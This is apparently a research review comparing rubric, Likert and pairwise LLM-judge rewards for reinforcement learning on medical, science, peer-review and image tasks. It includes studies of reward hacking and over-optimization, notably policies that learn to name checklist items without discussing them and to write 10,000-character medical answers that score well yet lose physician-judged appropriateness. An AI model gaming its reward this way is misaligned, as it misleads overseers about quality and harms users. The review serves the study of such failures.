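Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on 1,000 others. The Likert judge and the rubric judge differed only in the material they were given. Every rubric run in this comparison used implicit aggregation, so both judges returned one score from one call per response.

| Reward | No reference answer | With reference answer |
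|---|---|---|
| Likert | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the Likert run with a reference, the judge saw the reference answer. In the rubric run, only the rubric writer saw it.

A reference answer alone adds 7.8 points, and a rubric alone adds 8.1. Using both adds 12.0 points, less than the 15.9 expected if the two gains were independent. With a reference already available, the rubric adds only 4.2 points, about half its gain without one. This is likely because the rubric and the reference give the judge some of the same information about what a good response contains.

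In another run, the judge used HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, and the policy scored 34.8%, slightly less than with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers. The model-written rubrics may also have relied on physicians' knowledge, because the references were presumably HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved.

According to the paper, even the weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" the Likert reward with a reference. They scored 32.0% and 31.7%, and a gap of 0.3 points hardly supports that claim. The paper gives only one result per reward, so it doesn't show how much scores vary by chance between training runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports three runs of one rubric method, which scored 30.8, 31.8 and 33.0 on HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues' own ablations also list 37.2% for a recipe that appears to match the 35.9% run. A safer conclusion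 is that a rubric without a reference worked about as well as the Likert reward with one.

HealthBench favors rubric-trained policies because it scores responses against physicians' checklists. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the paper's main evaluations, so a policy that had only learned to satisfy checklists as GPT-4o-mini grades them would still score well.

### Rubrics from weaker writers

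If rubric training works by distillation, a weak rubric writer should produce little improvement. Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without reference answers and trained a policy on each set. The policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. GPT-4o's rubrics gave the best result, but those from Qwen-7B-Instruct, one of the weakest writers, still gave 31.9%, 8 points above the Likert run. However, these six runs used about 4,000 training prompts, while the Likert run used 3,500.

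GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and one of the six rubric writers, so in one run it applied rubrics that it had written itself from the prompt alone. Training with those rubrics gave 32.7%, a gain of 8.8 points. This result is consistent with the source claim, which concerns only new facts, but it is evidence against the view that self-written rubrics are useless as rewards.

One explanation is that the policy learned to include more relevant information. Self-written rubrics raised most judges' accuracy in *RubricBench* by only a few points, but almost any sensible medical checklist rewards a policy for mentioning more relevant details, and HealthBench gives credit for many of them.

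Gunjal and colleagues also varied the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with four judges and compared the scores on medical prompts with model-written rubrics:

| Judge | Rubric | Likert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |

The paper concludes that rubrics make results more consistent across judges, but the spread in scores narrowed only slightly, from 3.4 points with Likert scoring to 2.9 with rubrics. Even that narrowing disappears when the smallest judge is excluded. Among the other three, the Likert scores were within 0.5 points of one another, while the rubric scores still ranged over 2.9. The rubric helped the 7B judge a good deal and the 14B judge hardly at all, and there was no clear relationship between a judge's size and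 how well the policy it trained performed.

### Tests that don't use a rubric

For evidence from outside rubric scoring, Gunjal and colleagues trained a separate policy on science prompts and tested it on GPQA-Diamond. With implicit aggregation, the rubric policy's accuracy was up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than the Likert policy's. Its questions have known answers, so learning to please a judge wouldn't help. (GPT-4o checked which option a response had chosen if a program couldn't read it.)

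However, the improvement is small. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so if the Likert policy answered 30% to 40% of them correctly, a relative gain of 7% is 2 to 3 percentage points, or four to six questions.

The paper's 95% confidence intervals don't settle whether this difference is real. The researchers tested each trained policy ten times with the answer options shuffled, so the intervals measure how much the score varies with option order, but not how much it would vary if they trained the policy again. Retraining can change the score far more. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, three runs of one rubric method with a smaller policy scored 46.8%, 48.0% and 39.4% on the same benchmark. The GPQA result favors the defenders, but a difference of this size between single runs is weak evidence.

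In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tests. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn web and PDF documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric of about 11 weighted criteria. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately with each of four rewards, using the same questions and the same judge, Qwen3-32B. The first reward was a holistic score given without a rubric or reference answer. The second used a fixed list of general criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. The third compared the response with the reference answer, and the fourth used the question-specific rubric and explicitly combined the scores for its criteria.

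| Reward | HealthBench | IFEval | Mean of five other tests | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 44.43 | 34.20 | 53.61 | 49.53 |
| General rubric | 45.97 | 45.66 | 54.18 | 51.79 |
| Reference answer | 50.13 | 10.54 | 52.62 | 46.25 |
| Question-specific rubric | 41.45 | 54.88 | 54.50 | 52.69 |

The question-specific rubric had the highest overall average, 3.2 points above the judge with no rubric. IFEval accounts for 94% of that lead. It tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as those about length, keywords and format. Across the other six tests, the question-specific rubric averaged 52.3, the judge with no rubric 52.1, and the general rubric 52.8.

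The IFEval result is still good evidence for rubrics, since the gain is 20.7 points and doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. It suggests that training on many explicit criteria makes a policy better at meeting explicit requirements. It is much weaker evidence about whether rubrics improve writing or medical advice. On HealthBench, the policy trained with no rubric beat the one trained on question-specific rubrics by 3 points, and their 95% intervals (43.25–45.59 and 40.34–42.55) don't overlap.

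The reference-answer reward did best on HealthBench and collapsed on IFEval. Rewarding a policy for resembling one reference answer does little to teach it to keep to a word limit. The HealthBench ranking is also the reverse of the one Gunjal and colleagues found, where the rubric with a reference beat the reference-guided Likert reward by 4.2 points. Li and colleagues used a different policy and judge, scored criteria separately, and trained on questions from general documents rather than health conversations, any of which might explain the reversal.

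### Rubrics that add no information

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the question-specific rubrics contained facts from the source document, which the judge with no rubric was not given. The general rubric contained no such facts, so comparing it with no rubric comes closer to isolating the effect of listing criteria. The general rubric raised the average by 2.3 points, of which IFEval contributed 1.6, but the 95% intervals for the two averages overlap slightly. The two runs also differed in more than the list of criteria, because the judge made one decision per criterion with the rubric and one per response without it.

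A fixed rubric did worse than a direct judge in research by Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACTREVIEW*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base to write peer-review comments that identify a weakness in a paper and suggest how to fix it. After supervised fine-tuning, they continued with GRPO under three rewards, and GPT-5.4 scored the results:

| Training | Accuracy of diagnosis | Overall quality of diagnosis | Usefulness of suggestion | Overall quality of suggestion |
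|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, fixed rubric | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| GRPO, direct judge | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO, instance-specific rubric | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

Training with the fixed rubric gave results 4.4 to 8.3 points worse than training with the direct judge, and on three of the four measures it was worse than no reinforcement learning. Criteria that apply to every paper can't identify the experiment or section that matters in a particular one, and they may also have made the judge focus less on it.

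The instance-specific rubric beat the direct judge by 2.7 to 5.2 points. But GPT-5.4 had written the rubric after reading a human-written reference, a reference of its own, and a sample of the policy's outputs, so the rubric contained information about the right answer and the policy's usual mistakes. GPT-5.4 also supplied the reward and scored the results in the table. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model in these roles may affect their results. People compared the finished system with other systems and mostly agreed with GPT-5.4, but only GPT-5.4 scored the comparison of rewards.

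Rubrics did worse again in image generation. Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, trained a 12-billion-parameter image model for virtual try-on, which produces a picture of a person wearing a chosen garment. Many pictures can be correct, since the fabric may fall in different ways, so there is no single reference answer. GPT-5-mini supplied four rewards:

- a direct score between 0 and 1 for overall quality
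- a rubric that it wrote for each case without a reference, with a yes-or-no decision on each criterion
- a list of errors, which a formula converted into a score
- scores on five fixed aspects, such as realism and lighting, for which the judge counted errors internally and reported only the scores

GPT-5 then counted the errors in the trained models' pictures. Half of the test used flat product photographs of the garment, and the other half used photographs of someone wearing it.

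| Reward | Flat photograph | Worn garment |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Direct score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| Listed errors | 6.03 | 5.72 |
| Errors counted internally | 5.31 | 5.20 |

The model trained on the rubric did worse than the one trained on the direct score on both halves, and on worn garments it did no better than the starting model. A Qwen judge also ranked the direct-score model higher. Two measures that compare a generated picture with a real photograph, without a judge, gave the same ranking on both standard datasets that Ikezogwo and colleagues used. Even when GPT-5 scored the worn-garment pictures with rubrics, the direct-score model scored higher, 0.867 to 0.850.

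Asking the judge to list errors didn't help either. The lists were erratic. At one point in training, the judge found no errors in 24.5% of the pictures and as many as 26 in others. The reward was more useful when the judge counted errors internally and returned only scores. Much of that method's small lead over direct scoring on worn garments came from a rescaling step. Without it, the two methods scored 5.26 and 5.28.

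Even so, the five fixed aspects that the judge scores separately amount to a general rubric. The rubrics that failed in this study were detailed checklists that a model wrote for each case without knowing what a correct result would look like.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a general rubric with four criteria, including correctness and conciseness, using explicit aggregation. They report that it did worse than prompt-specific rubrics and attribute this to criteria that miss what a particular prompt requires.

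### One overall score from the same checklist

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from implicit aggregation, which outperformed explicit aggregation overall. This supports the identity claim, because implicit aggregation is the version closest to a plain Likert judge. If rubrics worked because of separate verdicts and a fixed formula, explicit aggregation should have done better. However, the researchers chose the explicit weights by hand and acknowledge that fixed weighted sums can be brittle, so a better formula might have reversed the result.

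*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the same question with tighter controls. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with rubrics that typically had 20 to 30 criteria, using ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the judge. The standard version added up the judge's separate verdicts on the criteria (explicit aggregation). In the control, the same judge used the same checklist to give one overall score (implicit aggregation). Both versions apparently needed one judge call per response. The researchers trained each version three times.

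DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the policies on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, based on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness uses a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Neither set of criteria appeared in training.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
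| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| One overall score, same checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Criteria in groups, same wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum of separate rubric verdicts raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever," one policy trained this way wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided consistently.

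Replacing the sum with one overall score improved both measures, by 2.8 points for coverage and 10.7 for appropriateness. The three runs trained with an overall score reached 36.6 to 36.8 for appropriateness, and the three trained with a sum reached 24.3 to 28.4. The difference was larger with an 8-billion-parameter policy, which reached 47.6 with an overall score and 29.5 with a sum. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, gave lower scores but the same order.

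To find out why, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how much each reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points but the overall score by only 1.4, an effect that could be zero. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test barely changed the summed reward (+0.3) but lowered the overall score by 4.5. No criterion forbade such tests, so the judge presumably relied on its own medical knowledge. Deleting the most important advice lowered both rewards only slightly (−0.9 and −1.2).

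These results complicate the argument from Meehl and Dawes that formulas combine judgments better than experts do. Their formulas predicted outcomes for people who mostly weren't trying to exploit the formulas, whereas a policy in training adapts to the formula that scores it. A fixed reward for each satisfied criterion encourages the policy to satisfy the easy ones.

The formula can also be changed to make this harder. ProRubric, the method that the paper proposes, divides the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of its criteria:

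$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is a group of criteria, $\tilde{w}_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it does not. In practice, a model rewrites each group as a short description, and the judge returns one verdict per description. Each description ends with a condition that voids the credit, such as delaying urgent care.

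Suppose one group in the bicarbonate rubric contains the formula, the safe dose, the reason for partial correction and the overcorrection pitfall, with a total weight of 3.6. The other three items form a second group with a total weight of 1.7. The response in the earlier table, which meets everything in the first group and nothing in the second, still gets 3.6/5.3, or 0.68. The response that omits only the safe dose loses credit for the whole first group, so its reward falls from 0.81 to 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, and it now ranks below the other response.

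In medicine, ProRubric did no better than a single overall score. In dialogue, the overall score recovered most of what the summed reward had lost on a broader measure of appropriateness. In science, the overall score improved on the summed reward by at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric gained 7.5 on average. The science criteria often require a particular derivation, and the researchers suggest that the judge struggles to weigh many such requirements at once. In writing, the summed reward still made the policy better than the untrained model, so scoring criteria separately isn't always harmful.

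The rubric's content also mattered. When the researchers added one fixed criterion requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the user, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the sum and from 36.7 to 44.1 with the overall score. This criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so some improvement was likely.

Using one overall score didn't fully solve the problem. The policy's answers averaged 10,700 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model, and still scored well below the untrained model's answers on appropriateness. Every reward in these medical comparisons used the rubric, so the experiment supports what the identity claim implies about how to use a checklist, but it doesn't show whether a plain Likert judge would have done better or worse.

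### What each comparison held fixed

The table lists the controls in each comparison. "One result" means the researchers reported a single figure for each reward and no spread across repeated training runs.

| Comparison | Judge for both rewards | Same information? | Judgments per response | Training runs per reward | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues: self-written rubric or Likert | GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 1 and 1 | One result | Physician rubrics, apparently with the training judge |
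| Gunjal and colleagues: rubric or Likert, both with reference | GPT-4o-mini | Partly: rubric writer or judge saw the reference | 1 and 1 | One result | Physician rubrics, apparently with the training judge |
| Li and colleagues: general rubric or none | Qwen3-32B | Yes | Several and 1 | One result | Seven tests, most with answer keys or program checks |
| Li and colleagues: question-specific rubric or none | Qwen3-32B | No | About 11 and 1 | One result | Same seven tests |
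| Ma and colleagues: fixed rubric or direct judge | GPT-5.4 | Apparently | Unclear | One result | GPT-5.4 again |
| Ma and colleagues: instance-specific rubric or direct judge | GPT-5.4 | No | Unclear | One result | GPT-5.4 again |
| Ikezogwo and colleagues: rubric or direct score | GPT-5-mini | Yes | 2 calls and 1 | One result | GPT-5, a Qwen judge and judge-free image measures |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*: sum or overall score | Doubao-mini | Yes, same checklist | Apparently 1 call each | Three | Separate physician criteria and judges from other companies |

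The rubric beat the single score on the main measure in the three comparisons where it carried extra information or used the reference differently. Results were mixed when the rubric added no information. A self-written rubric helped on HealthBench and a general one helped mainly on IFEval, but a fixed rubric for peer review and self-written rubrics for images did worse than a direct score. This matches the judging tests, where content mattered more than format, but the studies also differ in their tasks, models and tests.

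The comparison in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is the only one here that repeats the training runs and also gives both rewards the same judge, the same information and the same number of judge calls. Both rewards use a rubric, so the best-controlled evidence is about how to score a rubric. The case for using a rubric at all depends on training runs that were not repeated.

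## Scoring responses one at a time or against each other

Most of the rubric rewards discussed so far are pointwise: the judge scores each response alone. A judge can also compare two responses to the same prompt, with or without a rubric. Some systems that beat a conventional reward introduce a rubric and comparison at the same time. If comparing responses helps as much as adding criteria, part of the gain credited to rubrics comes from the comparison.

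### Ties and inflated scores

Suppose two responses to the bicarbonate prompt both meet all seven rubric items. Response A explains in detail how giving the full 780 mEq at once could harm the patient, and says to repeat the blood tests before giving more. Response B says only that rapid correction is risky and doesn't mention the tests. A is better, but with yes-or-no verdicts both earn 5.3 out of 5.3 points, for a score of 1.

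If A and B are the whole group, both advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing from the difference between them. If the group also contains two weaker responses that each score 0.68, A and B both get an advantage of 1, and training reinforces them equally.

Now suppose the judge compares A and B on each item, with a tie counting as half a win. A wins the item on why the first correction is partial, which has a weight of 0.7, and ties on the other six, which have a combined weight of 4.6. A's reward is (0.7 + 2.3)/5.3, or 0.57, and B's is 0.43, so their advantages are 1 and −1. This comparison rewards A's better explanation but not its advice about blood tests, which no item covers. Rewarding that advice would require another criterion or a judge that compares the responses as wholes.

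Some ties are correct, of course. Forcing a judge to choose between two equally good responses adds noise, which GRPO can then magnify.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, describe how tied scores undermined two versions of their reward. QUEST is a family of open models that search the web and write research reports. In the first version, the judge read one report at a time and gave each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. Roughly half of the resulting scores were about 1, so the reward barely separated good reports from poor ones. The researchers suspect that a judge tends to give high scores when it has no other report for comparison.

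They then had the judge compare each report with one written by a teacher model, awarding 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Early in training, the policy's reports were consistently worse than the teacher's, so almost all of them lost. Those verdicts may well have been right, but they gave almost every report the same reward of 0. Comparing responses therefore doesn't prevent equal rewards if the opponent is too strong.

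In the design they adopted, the judge reads the policy's report and a reference report together and scores both from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The score is the policy's share of the two weighted totals:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{J(r_{\text{cand}})}{J(r_{\text{cand}}) + J(r_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $J(r_{\text{cand}})$ is the total for the policy's report and $J(r_{\text{ref}})$ is the total for the reference. A score of at least 0.5 earns a reward of 1. Below 0.5, the reward drops to 0.75, 0.5 and then 0.25 in score bands 0.025 wide, and it is 0 for scores below 0.425. Suppose the reference averages 7 and three reports average 6.5, 6 and 5.5. Their scores are 0.48, 0.46 and 0.44, so they earn rewards of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 even though all three lose to the reference. The two rejected versions were preliminary trials, so they don't measure how much the final design improved the policy.

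### Comparison with the same rubric machinery

*Open Rubric System* tests comparison more directly. Its judge, an unmodified Qwen3-235B model, lists the differences between two responses and writes weighted criteria for that pair, following a fixed set of general principles. It then scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2, and a formula averages the scores. In the judging tests it does this in both orders and records "Same" if the verdicts conflict. The researchers removed or changed one part at a time and measured agreement with the labels in four sets of response pairs, reporting only two sets for some versions:

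| Version | RewardBench v2 | PPE (Chinese) | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 |
| No separate step for listing differences | 88.9 | 80.6 | 91.8 | 88.5 |
| Pointwise scoring | 86.1 | 76.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 | – | – |
| Original principles | 85.4 | 74.6 | – | – |

Switching to pointwise scoring lowered the average from 89.4 to 86.1. The last row is a control for the content of the principles, with the same prompt but the experts' original principles, before an automated search refined them against about 2,000 human-labeled pairs. Restoring the original principles lowered the score by 5.3 points on RewardBench v2 and 7.7 on PPE, slightly more than the 4.6 and 6.1 points lost by switching to pointwise scoring.

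The version with criteria written from the prompt alone apparently still compared responses, but it did no better than pointwise scoring. Comparison seems to have helped mainly because the judge could see both responses before deciding what to check. None of these versions compares responses without a rubric, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of comparison itself.

A judge that writes criteria after seeing both responses may already prefer one and choose criteria that justify it. According to the paper, its design reduces this risk but can't fully eliminate it.

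The researchers also trained the same starting policy on the same data with three rewards. Across five public tests, the policy averaged 68.4 with a scalar reward model, 69.4 with the pointwise rubric version and 71.3 with the full system. On these figures, comparing responses contributed 1.9 of the 2.9 points gained. However, JudgeMark-v2 alone accounts for 72% of the total gain, and the policy trained with the scalar reward model did best on EQ-Bench. The paper reports one result per reward.

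*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two ways of judging, using ten benchmarks. With GPT-4.1-mini writing the rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judging, accuracy averaged 71.3% when the judge compared responses and 42.1% when it scored them separately. When Qwen3-8B both wrote the rubrics and judged, accuracy averaged 58.9% for comparing and 57.3% for scoring separately.

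Worse judgment alone cannot explain a fall of 29 points. On IFBench, the pointwise judge was right on only 33.6% of pairs, probably because it scored many pairs as ties, which counted as errors. Much of comparison's apparent advantage in such tests may come from avoiding ties.

### The case for pointwise scoring

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that pairwise judging loses information. If a judge has labeled each response on each criterion, a developer can add up the labels to see which response scores higher, but can't recover the labels from a pairwise verdict. "A beats B" is true if A meets seven criteria and B meets six, but also if A meets one and B meets none. A developer who wants to know whether the policy has learned the safe bicarbonate dose needs the separate labels.

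This argument works against a judge that gives one overall preference. A judge that compares responses criterion by criterion, as in *Open Rubric System*, still shows where the responses differ. It leaves out only their absolute level, which GRPO discards anyway. Pointwise labels don't always yield a preference. For example, responses A and B above have identical labels.

The researchers' own test favors pointwise judging. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of Qwen3-1.7B and predicts GPT-4o's verdict on one criterion. The probe's totals identified the response that GPT-4o had scored higher in 92.4% of pairs on one dataset and 88.8% on another. Rubric-RM, the pairwise judge from *OpenRubrics*, reached at most 57.5% and 67.0%, even when the many outputs that a program couldn't read were left out. But the test treated GPT-4o's pointwise scores as the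 correct answers, and the probe had been trained to imitate them. The test also excluded pairs on which those scores tied.

In Xie and colleagues' training runs, policies trained with the 1.7B, 4B and 8B probes scored 0.643, 0.588 and 0.506 on held-out science rubrics, even though the larger probes agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many responses nearly the same high score, which left little variation within each group. Chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the gap.

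### Breaking ties without comparing responses

Jiang and colleagues keep pointwise scoring but replace each yes-or-no verdict with a margin, the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". If the judge assigns "true" a probability of 99% when checking whether response A explains the partial correction and 80% when checking B, the margins are 0.98 and 0.60, so the responses no longer tie. The margin measures the judge's confidence that the item is met, which may not match how well the response meets it.

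On InFoBench, the yes-or-no totals ranked 312 pairs correctly and 36 wrongly, and tied on 140. The margins resolved 98 of the ties correctly and kept 305 of the 312 correct rankings. Jiang and colleagues compare this with random margins, but those also scramble pairs that the judge had already ranked correctly. A tougher baseline, tossing a coin only for the ties, would be about 78% accurate, compared with 84% for the margins. On IFBench, where 115 of 444 pairs tied, the coin's 70.4% would almost match the margins' 70.9%.

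The same project trained a rubric writer and a pointwise judge on preference labels. Training rewarded the judge when it scored the preferred response above its average score for the other one. The system averaged 73.1% on the ten benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for the pairwise Rubric-RM. Training can therefore teach a pointwise judge to make distinctions that an untrained one misses.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

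Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MATRIXREWARD*, object to pointwise scores on two grounds. A 7 has no fixed meaning without a reference answer, and a weighted sum lets a gain on one criterion cancel a loss on another. (The first problem matters mainly within a group, since GRPO compares nothing else.) Their method compares every pair of responses on every criterion and records each response's win rate:

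$$M_{ik} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} z_{ijk}$$

Here $z_{ijk}$ is 1 if response $i$ beats response $j$ on criterion $k$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The result is a table with one row per response and one column per criterion. The method gives more weight to criteria that separate the responses in this group and less to criteria that duplicate others, then combines these weights with the rubric's original ones. After scaling the columns, it imagines an ideal response with the best value in every column and a worst response with the lowest. The reward is

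$$r_i = \frac{D_i^-}{D_i^+ + D_i^-}$$

where $D_i^+$ and $D_i^-$ are the response's distances from the ideal and the worst.

This doesn't remove every tie. Suppose there are three responses and two equally important criteria. One response wins every comparison on the first criterion and loses every one on the second, another does the opposite, and the third comes in the middle on both. All three get a reward of 0.5.

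Qwen3-8B averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks after training with the full method and 57.9 when pointwise scores replaced its pairwise comparisons. The 5.2-point difference probably overstates the benefit of comparing pairs, because the training judge also scored the benchmarks and 63% of the difference comes from AlpacaEval 2, which compares a policy's responses with another model's. Comparing every pair also took far more judge calls.

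Comparison can also improve the rubric and leave the scoring pointwise. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start from criteria that people wrote and add to them during training:

1. For each prompt, they pair eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
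3. A further step removes duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores each response alone against the expanded rubric.

Their example is a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a rubric whose only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. One response adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. Both get full marks. In the bicarbonate example, comparing A with B could produce a criterion about repeating the blood tests.

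The expanded rubrics improved results by up to 8% over the fixed ones, and they also beat a Likert judge on the researchers' two sets of held-out prompts. Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound on how far the training update can stray from the ideal one:

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the update under the true reward, $g_R$ is the update under the rubric, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the true criteria that the rubric omits. Adding a true criterion tightens the bound. But the derivation assumes that every criterion already in the rubric is right, so it doesn't account for the harm from adding a false one.

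### The number of judge calls

The number of judge calls per prompt depends on the number of responses ($n$), the number of criteria ($k$), and whether one call covers all the criteria. The last column is for 16 responses and seven criteria.

| Method | Calls per prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Likert score, or pointwise rubric in one call per response | $n$ | 16 |
| QUEST, if one call covers all criteria | $n$ | 16 |
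| Rubric-ARROW, including one call to write the rubric | $n+1$ | 17 |
| Pointwise rubric with one call per criterion, as with the small probes | $nk$ | 112 |
| Comparison with one response from the group, as in *Open Rubric System* | $n-1$ or more | 15 |
| MatrixReward, all criteria in one call per pair | $n(n-1)/2$ | 120 |
| MatrixReward, one call per criterion | $kn(n-1)/2$ | 840 |
| Online elicitation with eight pairs | about $n+9$ | 25 |

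*Open Rubric System* avoids the quadratic growth by picking one response at random from the group and comparing the others with it. Listing differences and writing criteria may take further calls, and judging in both orders doubles the number of comparisons. Calls also differ in how long they take. An 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts needed 10.7 times as much judging time as the 1.7B probe, which made about 112 checks.

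Shen and colleagues compared eight responses per prompt in pairs. Judging each criterion in a separate call for each pair took 112 calls per group and 2 billion judge tokens over the whole run, and the policy averaged 63.0. Judging all the criteria in one call per pair reduced this to 28 calls and 0.52 billion tokens, and the average fell only to 62.2. Their best standard pointwise baseline used 8 calls and 0.07 billion tokens and averaged 56.1. Nobody tested repeated pointwise scoring with as much judging as the pairwise runs used, so some of the gain may come from more judging rather than from comparison.

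### Credit for the comparison

Skeptics can fairly claim that part of rubric systems' gains comes from comparing responses, as in the *Open Rubric System* training runs, and that RLAIF compared responses before they did. Defenders can answer that the criteria still mattered when the judge compared responses. In the *Open Rubric System* runs, refining the principles helped at least as much as comparison did. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the pairwise judge averaged 71.3% with a rubric, while a judge without one, which presumably also compared responses, averaged 64.9%. But GPT-4.1-mini wrote those rubrics for another model to apply, so they may also have passed on some of its knowledge.

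Comparing responses doesn't by itself give the judge outside knowledge. A judge that wrongly treats 780 mEq as a safe first dose will prefer the dangerous response in a pair, just as it would give that response a higher score when scoring each one separately. Online elicitation could even turn the same mistake into a new criterion. Rezaei and colleagues prompt o3-mini to base each criterion on one of the two responses and not on its own knowledge, so a fact missing from both responses can't enter the rubric this way.

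Any outside knowledge in these systems comes from their other parts. *Open Rubric System* refined its principles against human labels, and Rezaei and colleagues began with human-written rubrics. QUEST's reward includes a separate check of whether the web pages a report cites support its claims.

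## Whether rubric rewards resist exploitation better than other judge rewards

A program that checks a numerical answer against the known one rarely rewards a wrong answer, so a policy can train against it for a long time without finding much to exploit. An LLM judge makes more mistakes, and a policy that earns reward from a mistake will repeat it. If rubric rewards behave like verifiable rewards, response quality should rise with the reward, or at least hold steady, during long training. If they behave like other judge rewards, the policy should learn to exploit the judge's errors, and the reward should keep rising after quality has started to fall. Researchers call this over-optimization and first measured it in the learned reward models of RLHF.

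### Telling excellent responses from good ones

The most favorable evidence comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, who report that carefully made rubrics substantially reduce over-optimization. Their theory identifies which scoring mistakes do the most harm. Suppose the true quality of the original policy's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward uses the same range of scores but may give them to the wrong responses. The average true quality after training is then:

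$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,p(u)\,du \quad\text{with}\quad p(u) \propto e^{u/\beta}$$

Here $u$ is the reward, $q(u)$ is the true quality of responses with that reward, and $p(u)$ is how often the trained policy produces them. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point. The exponential gives the highest-scoring responses far more weight. With $\beta=0.1$, responses from the top tenth by reward make up 63% of the trained policy's output, and those from the bottom half less than 1%. Misranking the best responses therefore misdirects most of the training, while confusing poor responses with terrible ones does little damage.

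Rubrics often fail to distinguish between good responses. In one of the paper's examples, two responses correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind a girl's eyes, and both score 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 compared them and revised the rubric, partly by adding a criterion that urgent imaging must confirm the diagnosis. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. The full method repeats this step, each time comparing the two candidate responses that score highest on the current rubric.

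Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model from the same family.

| Reward | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model, trained on the starting policy's responses | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Learned reward model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro responses added | 30.7% | 30.3% |
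| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Rubric revised using one pair of Gemini 2.5 Pro responses | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Rubric revised using four pairs from a pool of 16 models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

In longer runs, policies trained on the prompt-only rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair, peaked early and declined quickly. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics declined much later. But these curves only compare rubrics with other rubrics. The only rubric-free baseline, the learned reward model, won more comparisons than the prompt-only rubric did, but the paper reports only its final scores, not a training curve.

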